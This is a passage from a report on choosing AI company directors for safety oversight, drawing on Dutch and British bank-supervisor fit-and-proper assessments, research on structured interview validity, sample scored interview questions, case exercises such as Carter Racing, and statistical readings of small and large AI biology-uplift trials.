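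The committee was also uneasy about reassessments of sitting directors, where the same officials usually decided whether to open a case, investigated it and judged the result. Some directors claimed that supervisors had threatened them with reassessment to make their firms change course. The committee could not verify this, and DNB and the AFM agreed that such threats would be inappropriate.

In response to these complaints, the committee recommended that supervisors explain the criteria and stages in advance, announce an intended refusal by letter, and offer a meeting to discuss it. It also recommended that they involve experienced outsiders as senior advisers, appoint a confidential adviser for candidates with a complaint, and ensure that the people who open a reassessment don't also decide it. Firms should send better files that explain why they want the candidate on that particular board.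 The committee also wanted the law changed so that candidates could appeal in their own right.

### What the supervisors changed

DNB and the AFM had started making changes before the committee reported. Candidates had objected to junior interviewers who knew little about their business, so both supervisors drew up rules on when senior staff must attend, and candidates noticed the difference.

From early 2016 DNB also offered to record interviews and explicitly told candidates that they could bring a representative. Nearly all the candidates who spoke to Ottow and colleagues disliked this because it made them feel like suspects. The committee advised DNB to keep both options available on request but to stop advertising them. An AI developer that wants recordings, for example so that a second assessor can mark the interview later, should probably record every candidate and say so at the start.

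DNB also held fewer interviews. It interviewed candidates in 50% of its standard assessments in 2014, 39% in 2015 and 26% in the first half of 2016, and it aimed for no more than 20%. In 2015 the average assessment at a large bank took 106 days with an interview and 57 days without one, though harder cases were also more likely to need an interview, which may explain part of the difference.

By 2022 DNB had tightened the rules for second interviews. In 2016 the official coordinating the case also conducted the second interview, with one new colleague, and senior managers usually attended. According to the current factsheet, DNB sends different officials, always includes a senior manager and tells the candidate in advance why it is holding a second interview. The new panel has less reason to defend a first impression. But the factsheet does not mention an outside adviser on the panel, which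 was one of the committee's main recommendations. DNB also assures candidates that the interview is not an exam, but candidates in 2016 felt examined despite the same assurance.

### British practice in 2016

The committee took several of its ideas from visits in London to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England. British interviews followed a standard format, and candidates could read the main criteria in a public handbook. Every candidate received a written report of the interview. If questions remained, the supervisor set them out in the report so the candidate knew what a second interview would cover, but second interviews were rare.

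Senior advisers often took part. They were usually people with long careers in finance or business who worked for the supervisor part-time. Ottow and colleagues thought they counteracted the narrow outlook of officials who spend all their time on supervision.

The FCA also had different people assess candidates and make the final decision, as British law requires. A team that wanted to reject a candidate had to persuade a committee of senior FCA officials, which then sent her a warning notice with its reasons. She had 14 days to respond to a different committee, composed mostly of outside experts, which made the decision. She could then take the case to a tribunal outside the FCA, even if her firm had withdrawn the application.

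Candidates hardly ever used these rights. As in the Netherlands, firms usually withdrew their candidates once they heard a refusal was likely. The committee concluded that fear for their reputations kept people from objecting, however independent the appeal body was. An AI developer that turns down a candidate should therefore not take her silence as evidence that she agrees with the decision or that the process was fair.

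### Why refusal rates understate the effect

Because withdrawals are so common, counts of formal refusals are misleading. The Dutch figures show by how much:

| Year | DNB assessments | Formal refusals | Applications withdrawn | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,312 | 3 | 91 | 7.2% |
| 2012 | 1,242 | 13 | 108 | 9.7% |
| 2013 | 1,178 | 20 | 145 | 14.0% |
| 2014 | 1,737 | 2 | 101 | 5.9% |
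| 2015 | 1,949 | 6 | 72 | 4.0% |
| Total | 7,418 | 44 | 517 | 7.6% |

DNB formally refused only 0.6% of candidates over the five years. If the withdrawals count as failures too, as they do in DNB's own statistics, the share is 7.6%, or more than twelve times as high. (The years are not strictly comparable, because the total for 2015 includes 516 assessments of managers below board level.)

The failure rate was even higher among the candidates DNB interviewed, because DNB could approve a candidate on documents alone but had to interview candidates before refusing them. In 2014 it recorded 103 failures and, on a slightly narrower count of cases, 786 interviews. If nearly all the failures came after an interview, roughly one in eight interviewed candidates failed.

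The assessments clearly influenced who sat on Dutch boards, and by more than the 7.6% suggests, because the figures leave out candidates whom no firm nominated. One person told Ottow and colleagues that a firm had dropped a candidate who would have brought something new to its board, because it did not want a confrontation with DNB. Another said that firms used DNB's rules internally as a polite way to turn people down. Some candidates withdrew because they were afraid of the interview.

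It is unclear whether this influence improved the boards, because a firm that avoids an unusual candidate may be rejecting a bad director or a good one. The failures that DNB recorded also had little to do with judgment under pressure. About three-quarters of those in 2015 were wholly or partly due to candidates' lack of knowledge, particularly on the investment advisory committees of small pension funds. An interview can detect missing knowledge fairly easily, and this is some evidence that the Dutch interviews did so. It gives little indication of whether they could have identified a director who would stand up to a chief executive.

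### Why it is hard to tell whether the interviews work

The predictive validity of these interviews is hard to measure because candidates who fail never become directors at that firm, so they have no later performance there to compare with their interviews.

A supervisor's records can't show how well its interviews screen out dangerous directors, because they don't show how rejected candidates would have performed. Suppose a supervisor interviews 100 candidates and rejects ten, and five of the 90 who join boards later do serious damage. If all ten rejected candidates would have done the same, the interviews stopped ten of the fifteen dangerous directors. If the ten would have performed like everyone else, the interviews stopped at most one dangerous director and turned away at least nine decent ones.

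Comparing directors who were interviewed with those who were approved on paper would not show whether interviews work. DNB interviews people whose files are unclear or whose posts are important, so they would probably run into more trouble than the others even if the interviews worked well. A bank's results are also a poor measure, because they depend on interest rates, the economy and a dozen other people on the board.

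A supervisor could learn more by having the panel score every interview, approving candidates as usual, and checking years later whether those who barely passed were more likely to face a reassessment. The ECB's list of triggers would provide a record of what went wrong. The officials who open reassessments should not see the old scores, or they will watch the low scorers more closely and find more fault with them. The comparison would still cover only people who passed, which usually makes an interview look less predictive than it is.

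The Dutch evaluation did not do this, and was not meant to. Its evidence that the assessments were effective is mainly the opinion of people in the industry. They said that firms now thought harder about whom to nominate. That is plausible and useful, but any demanding assessment could have the same effect, even one that tested the wrong things.

### What AI developers can copy

Several parts of the procedure would work without legal backing. Interviewers can read the file first and spend the interview on what it leaves unclear. They can publish the criteria but not the questions, which would have helped the candidate who did not know what DNB wanted. If they have doubts, they can arrange a second interview with different interviewers and tell the candidate what it is about. They can also include an experienced outsider who does not depend on the chief executive for work, and give rejected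 candidates written reasons.

A company can also borrow the supervisors' practice of conditional approval. If a candidate reasons well but cannot follow a safety evaluation, the committee could appoint her on condition that she spends two days with the testing team before her first vote on a release. Like the ECB, it should reserve such conditions for shortcomings that the candidate can fix quickly and the company can easily check.

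AI developers have less reason to copy the supervisors' practice of interviewing only some candidates. DNB handled well over a thousand assessments a year and had to choose whom to meet. An AI developer may appoint two or three directors a year and can easily interview all of them, including the ordinary board members who will make up the safety committee that the White House accord asks for. The ECB would not be obliged to interview most of those members.

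The complaint about Solvency II is also a warning for panels of engineers, who will be tempted to ask about model architectures because they know the answers and can mark them with confidence. They could end up choosing a committee whose members all understand the test report but defer to the person who wrote it.

### What does not carry over

A bank supervisor can compel a candidate to explain herself and can later remove her from the board, while a company's nomination committee can only ask her questions. If she says that a confidentiality agreement prevents her from discussing why she left her last board, the committee has to decide how much to hold her silence against her. The committee is also less free than a supervisor to take a chance on someone, because removing a director who disappoints may mean a public fight with shareholders or colleagues.

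Banks also have agreed measures of risk. A panel can show a candidate a bank's capital and liquidity figures and see whether she notices that one is close to the legal minimum. There are rules about what the figures mean, so the interviewers will mostly agree on whether she read them correctly. An AI developer's panel might show her that a model gave worrying advice in nine of forty test runs, but there is no rule for how many are too many, and the interviewers may disagree. They would have to judge how she handles the uncertainty, which takes more skill than checking whether she spotted a low number.

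The supervisor's file on the firm is the hardest thing for other interviewers to replace. The official who asks about property loans has years of inspection reports that the bank's management did not write. A nomination committee can see far more of its own company's papers, but most of them will have come through the executives whom the new director is supposed to oversee. An outside interviewer may have only press reports. Before the interview, the committee should therefore get some material that management has not summarised, such as the full test reports and the external auditor's letters, and give it to whoever will ask the candidate about the company's main risks.

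## Writing interview questions and rating the answers

Even interviewers who have read the full test reports can learn very little from a candidate if they ask whatever comes to mind. There is good evidence on how to do better, because psychologists have followed up so many job interviews.

### What makes an interview structured

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and is rated on the same scale, so the interviewers have to settle both before they meet anyone. They base the questions on the behaviours the job requires, fix the wording and order, and agree which follow-up questions, or probes, they may ask.

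Suppose a director interviews two candidates without a plan. The first mentions that she rowed at university, as he did, and they talk about rowing for ten minutes before he asks what attracts her to the board. The second arrives late, and he asks her to explain how she would have handled the attack on Hugging Face. Afterwards he thinks that the first is a natural leader and the second was rather defensive. He may be right, but the first interview was friendlier and easier, so he can't tell how much of the difference came from the candidates.

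His early impressions also affect how he interprets later answers. He takes a vague answer from the rower as modesty and an equally vague one from the late arrival as evasion. With prepared questions, a candidate who starts badly still gets the same chance as everyone else to do well on the fourth question. If the interviewer has to mark that answer separately, he is more likely to notice if it is good.

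*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts the average predictive validity of structured interviews at .42 and that of unstructured ones at .19. If interview scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen candidates would perform better about 64% of the time with a structured interview and about 56% with an unstructured one, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Structure helps a good deal, but interviewers will still often be wrong.

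In a structured interview, interviewers can't pursue an interesting remark at length, and candidates may find the format stiff. The committee can leave ten minutes at the end for open conversation, as long as nobody scores it.

### Asking about the future or the past

Interviewers can describe a problem and ask the candidate what she would do (a situational question). They can also ask what she did in a past situation, usually starting with "tell me about a time when" (a past-behaviour question).

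A situational question gives every candidate the same problem, including those who have never worked near an AI company. But it only reveals what a candidate thinks she would do, or thinks she ought to say. With a past-behaviour question, she describes something that happened, and the interviewer can press her on the details and perhaps check them with a referee. The drawback is that candidates have very different experiences to draw on. One may have stood up to an angry chief executive over a chemical plant, while another with equally good judgment may never have had to.

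It is unclear whether situational or past-behaviour questions better predict performance in complex senior jobs. Sackett and colleagues combine both types in their figure for structured interviews, and their review does not compare them. They suggest situational questions for candidates who lack experience in the field and past-behaviour questions for those who have it, but warn that the two types may not predict performance equally well.

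Their figures for situational judgment tests, in which people choose between several responses to a described problem, are loosely related. The average validity was .26 both for tests that ask what a person *should* do (96 studies) and for tests that ask what she *would* do (22 studies). Asking people to predict their own behaviour apparently worked no better than asking them for the best answer. But both kinds of question are hypothetical, so the result doesn't show whether questions about the past would have worked better.

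Some indirect evidence supports asking about the past. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, count "tell me about a time when" questions among the methods that sample how people behave in a job. On average, these methods predicted performance better than tests of general traits such as personality.

A committee should probably ask both types of question. Most board candidates have decades of decisions to talk about, but few of those decisions will have involved an AI model.

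### A situational question about launch pressure

The question below mainly tests whether a candidate separates the safety question from the commercial one, which is the third of the six behaviours listed earlier. The interviewer reads it aloud and gives the candidate a printed copy.

> Management plans to release a new model on Thursday. A rival released a similar one last week, and two large customers have said they will leave if yours is late. This morning you learn that the testers have not finished one planned set of cyberattack tests. The chief executive tells you that every finished test was clean and that the other directors are content. What would you do between now and Thursday?

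The interviewer then asks any of these probes that she has not already answered:

- What would you want to know first, and whom would you ask?
- The chief executive says that a delay would cost $40 million. What, if anything, does that change?
- What could you learn by Wednesday that would change your mind?

The probe about the $40 million matters most here. The cost of a delay is a good reason to look for a faster way to finish the tests, and it may affect whether a small risk is worth taking, but it doesn't change how dangerous the model is.

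| Score | What she might say | Why it gets this score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'd back management. We can't lose two customers that size over one set of tests, and if the rest were clean the risk can't be very high." | Her estimate of the danger shrinks because the customers are valuable. |
| 3 | "I'd ask the head of testing what's missing and how long it would take. Then the board would have to balance that against the customers." | She treats the danger as a separate question and knows whom to ask. When the interviewer mentions the $40 million, she repeats that it is a balance and can't say how she would strike it. |
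| 5 | "I'd ask the head of testing what those tests could find that the others couldn't. If it's something we couldn't undo after release, I'd hold the model and ring both customers myself. If we could catch it and fix it, I'd let those two have it on Thursday and finish testing before anyone else does. Forty million makes me want the tests done faster. It doesn't make the model any safer." | She works out the danger first, then weighs it against the cost and explains how the answer would affect her decision. |

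A candidate who would withhold the model from everyone could also get a 5 if she kept the two questions separate and gave her reasons. "I never let money into a safety decision" sounds principled but is a weak answer, because directors have to weigh money against risk and it doesn't explain how she would do that.

### A past-behaviour question about launch pressure

This question tests the fourth behaviour, holding a position against a persuasive chief executive and giving it up only for a good reason.

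> Tell me about a time when someone senior to you, or most of the people in the room, wanted a decision that you thought was wrong. It doesn't have to involve AI, and you can leave out names.

The wording leaves out which way the pressure went so that a candidate can describe people who wanted to rush or people who wanted to wait. The interviewer asks the follow-up questions in a fixed order. What did you know at that point? What exactly did you say? How did they reply? Did your view change, and if so, what changed it? The interviewer asks last how things turned out, to limit hindsight bias.

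A weak answer doesn't describe a specific occasion. A candidate might say, "I've always been known for speaking my mind. We had a very open culture at my last company, and nobody could have pushed me into anything." The interviewer should then ask once more for a particular case. If the candidate still only describes her character, she gets a 1.

A candidate who gets a 3 describes an actual event, but she did little in it. "The chief executive wanted to open the new plant in March, and I told the meeting that was too early. He said the contractor had signed it off. I wasn't happy, but I made sure the minutes recorded my objection." She spoke up, which many people don't. But she can't say what would have satisfied her, or whether she stopped objecting because of the contractor's signature or because the chief executive was annoyed.

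The following answer would get a 5:

"Our hospital was moving its drug records to a new system on a Monday, because the old licence was running out. I asked for the trial results and found that nobody had tried it at a weekend, when we have half the staff. The chief executive was furious and said I was costing us £200,000. I asked him what a ward would do if the system crashed on a Sunday, and he didn't know, so I voted against the move. The next day the head nurse showed me a paper backup I hadn't known about, which they'd practised twice. I rang the chief executive and told him I'd changed my mind."

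In this story, the candidate ends up agreeing with the chief executive. She still gets full marks because she kept her position when he was merely angry and changed it when she learned something new. If she had phoned him that evening and agreed because she felt bad about the argument, she would have scored much lower, a difference an assessor would miss by marking only the outcome.

The story may also be partly invented or well rehearsed, a problem that affects every kind of test.

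### Rating the answers separately

Two assessors should listen to each interview and write down what the candidate says, as close to word for word as they can. After the candidate leaves, they score every answer against the scale without speaking to each other. They compare scores only after both have handed them in.

If the two assessors talk before recording their ratings, the more senior one will probably give an opinion first and the other will adopt it. The committee would then receive two ratings that reflect only one person's judgment.

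Suppose the assessors give the hospital story a 5 and a 2. If their notes show that the second assessor missed the head nurse's backup and thought the candidate had simply given in, he can correct his score. If he heard that detail but believes that a director should never reverse a vote, the assessors disagree about what the scale means, so the committee should clarify the description and have them rescore every candidate on that question. In either case, the committee should keep the original scores, since they are its only record of how far the assessors agreed before they influenced each other.

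If the committee records its interviews, the assessors can also score every candidate's answer to one question before moving on to the next. A candidate's brilliant first answer is then less likely to raise the score for a mediocre second one.

Sackett and colleagues report that assessment centre ratings predicted performance better when the assessors included both psychologists and managers than when they were all psychologists or all managers. It seems sensible, then, for an interview panel to pair someone trained in assessment with someone who has sat on a board.

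Research on supervisors gives a rough idea of how much two raters can disagree. Even when two supervisors have watched the same employee at work, perhaps for years, their ratings of the employee's job performance correlate at only about .52 to .60, on the averages that Sackett and colleagues cite. The correlation is lower for highly complex jobs, at .48. In a more recent review, it was .46 for managers and .61 for other staff.

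Interviewers may agree more than this, because they hear the same answers and use the same scale. But their agreement is weaker evidence, because both saw the candidate on the same day, when she may have been unusually tired.

Averaging two independent scores cancels out some of each assessor's errors. If single assessors' scores correlate at .5, the standard formula gives a reliability of .67 for the average of two scores and .75 for the average of three. Since predictive validity can be no higher than the square root of reliability, a second assessor raises the maximum validity from about .71 to .82, and a third raises it only to .87. The benefit depends on the assessors making their errors independently, which is another reason to keep them from conferring before they score.

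An AI developer appoints too few directors to estimate how closely its assessors agree from interviews with real candidates. It could ask 20 or 30 volunteers, such as directors of other companies, to do practice interviews, and have the assessors rate the recordings.

### Why the older validity figures were too high

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary was the standard source on hiring methods for more than 20 years. It gave structured interviews a validity of .51, the same as cognitive ability tests. Sackett and colleagues concluded that many of its figures were too high because researchers had overcorrected for a statistical problem called range restriction.

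Suppose the café owner in the earlier example had hired only applicants whose coffee scored at least eight out of ten. Her staff's scores would differ by two points at most, and differences in punctuality or cheerfulness can easily matter more than that. The coffee test would seem to predict very little, although it might have predicted well across all the applicants, including those who scored two. Range restriction means that the people in a study vary less than the applicants did, which makes a test look worse than it is.

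Researchers can correct for this by comparing the spread of scores among applicants with the spread among the people hired. If an employer selects on the test alone and hires the top half of its applicants, the spread among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants, and the correction can raise a modest correlation by about two-thirds.

But in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested people who had already been hired some other way. Suppose the café owner had hired on references and only later asked her staff to make coffee. Her staff would include both good and bad coffee makers, so there would be little to correct. Sackett and colleagues calculated that even if the original hiring method correlated at .5 with the new test, and the employer took only the top 30% of applicants, the spread of test scores among staff would still be 90% of the spread among applicants. The right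 correction would then be about a tenth.

Earlier reviewers had measured range restriction in the few studies that allowed it, mostly studies of real applicants, and applied the same large correction to all the others. A 1994 review of interviews by McDaniel and colleagues took its correction from 14 of 245 studies, which raised the figure for structured interviews from .37 to .51. In 2014 Huffcutt and colleagues had no data on how existing employees had been chosen, so they assumed that employers had hired only one applicant in twenty, and arrived at .70. Sackett and colleagues removed the corrections they thought had no sound basis and combined the two reviews, which gave .42.

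They kept a separate correction for disagreement between supervisors. If supervisors can't agree on who performs well, even an excellent test will correlate poorly with their ratings, so researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the supervisors' agreement. With agreement of .60, an observed correlation of .31 becomes .40.

The revised figures for the methods most relevant to choosing a director are:

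| Method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 |
| Work sample tests | .54 | .33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 |
| Assessment centres | .37 | .29 |
| Situational judgment tests | not included | .26 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 |

In a work sample test, the candidate does a piece of the actual job, much as in a case exercise. Some of the changes in the table have causes other than range restriction. The figure for work samples fell because a newer review replaced an old one. The figure for experience fell because the older studies counted time in the current job, whereas the new figure covers experience before hiring. At .07, the number of years on a CV predicts almost nothing, though particular kinds of experience could still help.

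The figure for assessment centres varies between summaries. It is .29 in the 2022 paper's text and main results, but .28 in two other tables. A year later, Sackett and colleagues raised it to .33 because they had learned that supervisors agree less about managers, who are most of the people attending these centres, and lower agreement calls for a larger correction. They had no new evidence that assessment centres worked better. They also reported a figure of only .23 for cognitive ability tests, from a new review of 113 studies from this century.

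A committee should not choose a method based on small differences in the table, because the rows come from different studies with different measures of performance. In studies where the same people took both kinds of test, assessment centres reached .44 and cognitive ability tests .22, a much bigger gap than in the table.

Validity also varies widely around these averages. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of structured interviews lies between .18 and .66 in 80% of settings. At the bottom of that range, a structured interview predicts no better than the average unstructured one. In an article published by SIOP, a professional society for psychologists who study work, O'Shea and Luscombe of the Human Resources Research Organization call on researchers to find out which ways of developing, running and scoring structured interviews explain this variation. Until they do, a committee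 can't assume that its own interview has average validity just because it uses a script.

### Objections to the revision

Most of the published criticism concerns cognitive ability tests, which had been the field's preferred method for decades. The critics mainly dispute the claim that range restriction is small in studies of existing employees.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered several commentaries in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (2023). Ones and Viswesvaran had pointed out that ability tests show similar correlations in studies of applicants and of existing staff, which suggests that range restriction affects both about equally. They relied partly on a large set of studies by the US Employment Service. Sackett and colleagues replied that none of the employers in those studies had used the test to choose staff, so they would expect the correlations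 to be similar.

Ones and Viswesvaran also defended the estimate behind the old figure of .51. Hunter, who produced the estimate in 1983, had no data on applicants, so he pooled workers from many jobs instead and found that their scores varied about 50% more than those of workers in a single job. Sackett and colleagues applied much the same method, with an adjustment for the pooling, to a later set of about 38,000 workers and found a difference of only 6%. This reply is strong because it tests Hunter's method on comparable data.

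Oh, Mendoza and Le objected that range restriction can be severe among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agreed that it can, if the original hiring method was very similar to the new test or the employer was extremely selective, but thought it implausible that most of the studies were like this. In the 2022 paper, they had also redone the calculation with the most range restriction they considered plausible. The figure for structured interviews rose from .42 to .45, or to .48 if they also assumed less agreement between supervisors. A committee would make the same choices with any of these numbers.

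The critics had also quoted an older review by Schmitt and colleagues, which found similar correlations in the two kinds of study. Sackett and colleagues quoted the rest of the sentence, in which Schmitt and colleagues reported lower correlations where employers had used the test to select people. For ability tests, the correlations were .34 among existing staff, .30 among applicants when employers ignored the scores, and .26 when they used them. One would expect this pattern if using a test to hire people restricts the range of scores.

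Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomed the lower figures but considered it dubious to use corrected validities for selection at all. Sackett and colleagues answered that an employer wants to know how well a test works among applicants, so a correction is legitimate when the necessary data exist. Readers who agree with Schoen can use the uncorrected averages, which are still higher for structured interviews (.32) than for unstructured ones (.13).

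The dispute over cognitive ability tests continues. In September 2025, several of the critics jointly published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which supports continuing to use these tests in hiring and admissions. The dispute matters less for boards than for most employers, because people shortlisted for a board seat have usually shown that they can reason well.

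### What the figures leave out for directors

Cucina and Hayes raised an objection that matters more here, arguing that supervisors' ratings may be a poor measure of performance. For example, they said ability tests predict handgun marksmanship better than they predict those ratings. Sackett and colleagues acknowledged the problem and said their conclusions apply only to supervisors' ratings of overall job performance.

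A director has no ordinary supervisor. The chair may review her work each year, but he will mostly see whether she reads the board papers, attends meetings and asks useful questions. She might do all of this well for five years, then yield to pressure on the one launch that mattered, and still have an excellent average rating.

Sackett and colleagues give no separate figure for directors, and one would be hard to produce for decisions this rare. If a board faces one serious launch dispute every few years, researchers would need a great many boards, and an agreed way to tell which directors had been right, to calculate a correlation.

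Structured interviews probably keep their advantage over unstructured ones when the candidates are directors. In any job, candidates are hard to compare if they were asked different questions, and first impressions are at least as likely to mislead when the candidate is distinguished and charming. But a nomination committee should not tell shareholders that its interview has a validity of .42, because that figure describes how well interviews predict supervisors' ratings of performance in ordinary jobs.

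## Setting a case exercise on an ambiguous finding

An interviewer mostly has to take a candidate's word for how she handles evidence. If the committee gives her a test report and 90 minutes to reach a decision, it can watch her do it. The answer shouldn't be so obvious that every candidate finds it, and the case should be new to her so that the exercise doesn't just test her memory.

### How an assessment centre works

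A case exercise is often one part of an assessment centre. The organisers choose the behaviours they want to see, then design several exercises that resemble parts of the job. A director might write a short note on a file of documents, defend the note in a presentation to a panel, and do a role-play with someone acting as the chief executive.

In each exercise the director has to produce her own answer rather than pick one from a list. In *Guidelines and Ethical Considerations for Assessment Center Operations*, Joiner (2000) says a procedure should be called an assessment centre only if it includes at least one job-related simulation of this kind, and usually several. An interview combined with a personality questionnaire would not qualify.

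The assessors train beforehand by rating recordings and comparing their scores. During an exercise they take notes as they would in an interview, then score each behaviour instead of each answer. Health Education England, in its guidance for the English health service, recommends standard instructions and a scoring framework for every exercise, with a structured interview alongside.

The organisers also draw up a grid that shows which behaviours the assessors will rate in which exercise. For the six behaviours listed earlier, it might look like this:

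| Behaviour | Written note | Presentation | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what a test could have missed | yes | yes | |
| Says what would change her mind | yes | yes | yes |
| Separates safety from commerce | yes | | yes |
| Holds her position against pressure | | yes | yes |
| Acts without certainty | yes | yes | |
| Finds out who is deciding, and when | yes | | yes |

The gaps are deliberate because assessors scoring a written note could only guess whether she would stand up to anyone.

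### Who uses these exercises

South Korea has used an assessment centre to choose senior officials since 2006. The Ministry of Personnel Management's *Senior Civil Service Candidates* describes six competencies, including problem recognition and the ability to reconcile conflicting interests. Assessors score each from 1 to 5, and a candidate needs an average of 2.50 to pass. The assessors include current and former officials, professors and personnel specialists, who must complete training and observe several real assessments before they can rate anyone. (The ministry gives the number of assessors as nine in one place and seven in another. Nine would assess six candidates.)

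The ministry's *The Senior Civil Service* describes four exercises that each candidate does. She answers a journalist's questions about a policy, settles a dispute between two people, negotiates a compromise with two other candidates, and works through a file on three pending problems. She has 50 minutes to prepare the file, followed by a 30-minute interview. The four exercises take nearly five hours, including preparation.

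Company directors rarely do anything similar before they are appointed. *Final assessment phase*, a recruitment guide from ACEVO, a British association of charity leaders, says that formal assessment is "not usually used in non-Executive appointments".

Directors take case exercises for professional qualifications. Britain's Institute of Directors sets a three-hour exam based on board papers (*Diploma in Company Direction*, 2022). The candidate takes the role of a new non-executive director and writes notes for the next board meeting that assess the company's position, recommend a way forward and say what further information the board needs. The institute publishes the question in advance but changes the company every time and keeps the papers secret until the exam starts. An AI developer could do the same, so that candidates would know what kind of task to expect but couldn't rehearse an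 answer.

NACD, the American association of company directors, has used cases that unfold in three or four steps. At each step the candidate chooses from a list of actions, and she cannot go back once new information arrives. She loses points for unnecessary or premature actions. This penalty is useful to borrow because a candidate who asks for every document she can think of has not shown that she knows which one matters.

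Passing such an exam is not known to make anyone a better director. IFC (2013), the World Bank's arm for private business, quotes a statement that no published study had linked certification to better performance on a board. The same passage cites unpublished IoD research on directors who failed. Eighteen months after failing, more than half had left the board or their company no longer existed, but this means little without the same figure for directors who passed.

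Even some bodies whose members judge risk from files do not appear to test candidates with a sample file. Members of the Parole Board for England and Wales read a dossier on a prisoner, question witnesses and decide whether release would endanger the public. According to the board's *Candidate Information Pack* (2023), candidates described three past experiences in up to 250 words each and then attended interviews. The pack lists no exercise with a sample dossier, although new members practised the work during months of training.

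### Carter Racing

Business schools have long taught *Carter Racing*, a case by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin about a decision under launch pressure. The owners of a racing team must decide whether to enter their car in a race after a series of engine failures. *Speed Ventures* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021), a later version, gives them one hour to decide. The team is short of money and would get back only half of its $15,000 entry fee if it withdrew. A sponsor is considering a contract worth $1 million a year if the car finishes in the top five.

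The day is cold, and the owners wonder whether cold weather causes the engine failures. They have the temperature for each race in which the engine failed. Some of those days were cool and others warm, so temperature doesn't seem to matter. In the second part of *Speed Ventures*, one of the owners has data that appear to rule out temperature as the cause, but still calls the engine mechanic for his opinion.

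The data leave out the races in which the engine didn't fail. Without those races, nobody can work out how often it fails at a given temperature, and most players don't think to ask for the missing data.

The figures are a disguised version of those for the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers and managers had argued over whether cold would stop the rubber seals in the booster rockets from working. They looked at earlier flights with damaged seals and saw no clear link to temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights. Only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had seal damage, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below, and the morning of the *Challenger* launch was colder than any of those flights.

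There seems to be no published count of how many groups choose to race, so an assessor has no standard for judging whether a candidate who spots the missing races has done better than most people.

The case is also too well known to use on a real candidate. In *Carter Racing Exercise?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, someone remembers playing it in a communication class and learning about *Challenger* afterwards. This is one person's recollection, but many candidates on a board shortlist will have been to business school, where they may have seen the case. A candidate who knew it would quickly ask for the missing races, and the assessors couldn't tell whether she would have noticed the gap herself. She may also remember the moral as "don't race" and delay an AI model for that reason alone.

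An AI developer can still hide the same kind of gap in a new story. The new story should not, however, have a right answer known from history, as Carter Racing does. That feature works well in a classroom, but a test of how a director handles an ambiguous finding needs a case file on which competent people would disagree.

### A fictional trial nine days before launch

In this invented case, an AI developer called Calder plans to release a model named Heron in nine days. Its safety team recruited 48 people with no laboratory experience and gave them five days to make harmless bacteria glow. The task uses some of the skills needed for more dangerous work. The team drew lots to decide who could use Heron. Nine of the 24 people with Heron succeeded, compared with five of the 24 without it.

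Calder's safety policy requires extra safeguards if a model raises novices' success rate by 15 percentage points or more. The head of product tells the board that the trial "found no significant effect on novices", which is true but doesn't mean that Heron is safe.

The success rates are 37.5% with Heron and 20.8% without it, a difference of about 17 percentage points. With so few people, luck could easily account for much of that. Statisticians measure the likely influence of luck with a standard error, which here is:

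√(0.375 × 0.625 ÷ 24 + 0.208 × 0.792 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.129, or 12.9 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 25 points, on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −9 to +42 points. Other formulas suit small samples better but give similar limits here. Roughly speaking, the results are compatible with any true effect in that range, so Heron might make novices slightly worse at the task or triple their success rate.

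"Not significant" means only that the interval includes zero. If Heron made no difference, chance alone would still produce a lead at least this large about one time in six. But a trial this small would also miss many real dangers. If Heron doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%, the trial would show a significant difference only about a third of the time.

The head of product also wrongly judged the effect against zero instead of the 15-point threshold in Calder's policy. The best estimate is just over 15 points, and the interval extends well above and below that threshold. A candidate who says the trial proves that Heron nearly doubles a novice's chances makes the opposite mistake, because they treat an uncertain estimate as proven.

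More testing would help less than people expect. If Calder doubled the trial and got the same success rates, the interval would run from about −1 to +35 and still include zero. With 80 people in each group, it would run from about +3 to +31. That would be good evidence that Heron helps novices, but it would not show whether the help exceeds 15 points. Calder would need about 600 people in each group to narrow the interval to five points either side, so at some point the board has to decide without knowing whether the help exceeds 15 points.

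Candidates don't need to know any formulas for this. The trial report should include the interval, and a candidate who asks "48 people isn't many, so what could we have missed?" has understood the main point.

### A real trial with an ambiguous result

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

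The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did no better, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

So few people succeeded that the researchers could learn little about the main measure from the trial. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the actual rate in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

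Other measures looked less reassuring. Growing cells was the easiest of the core tasks, and 68.8% of people with AI succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis afterwards, it is weaker evidence than the main measure would have been, but it suggests a modest benefit that the count of finishers did not show.

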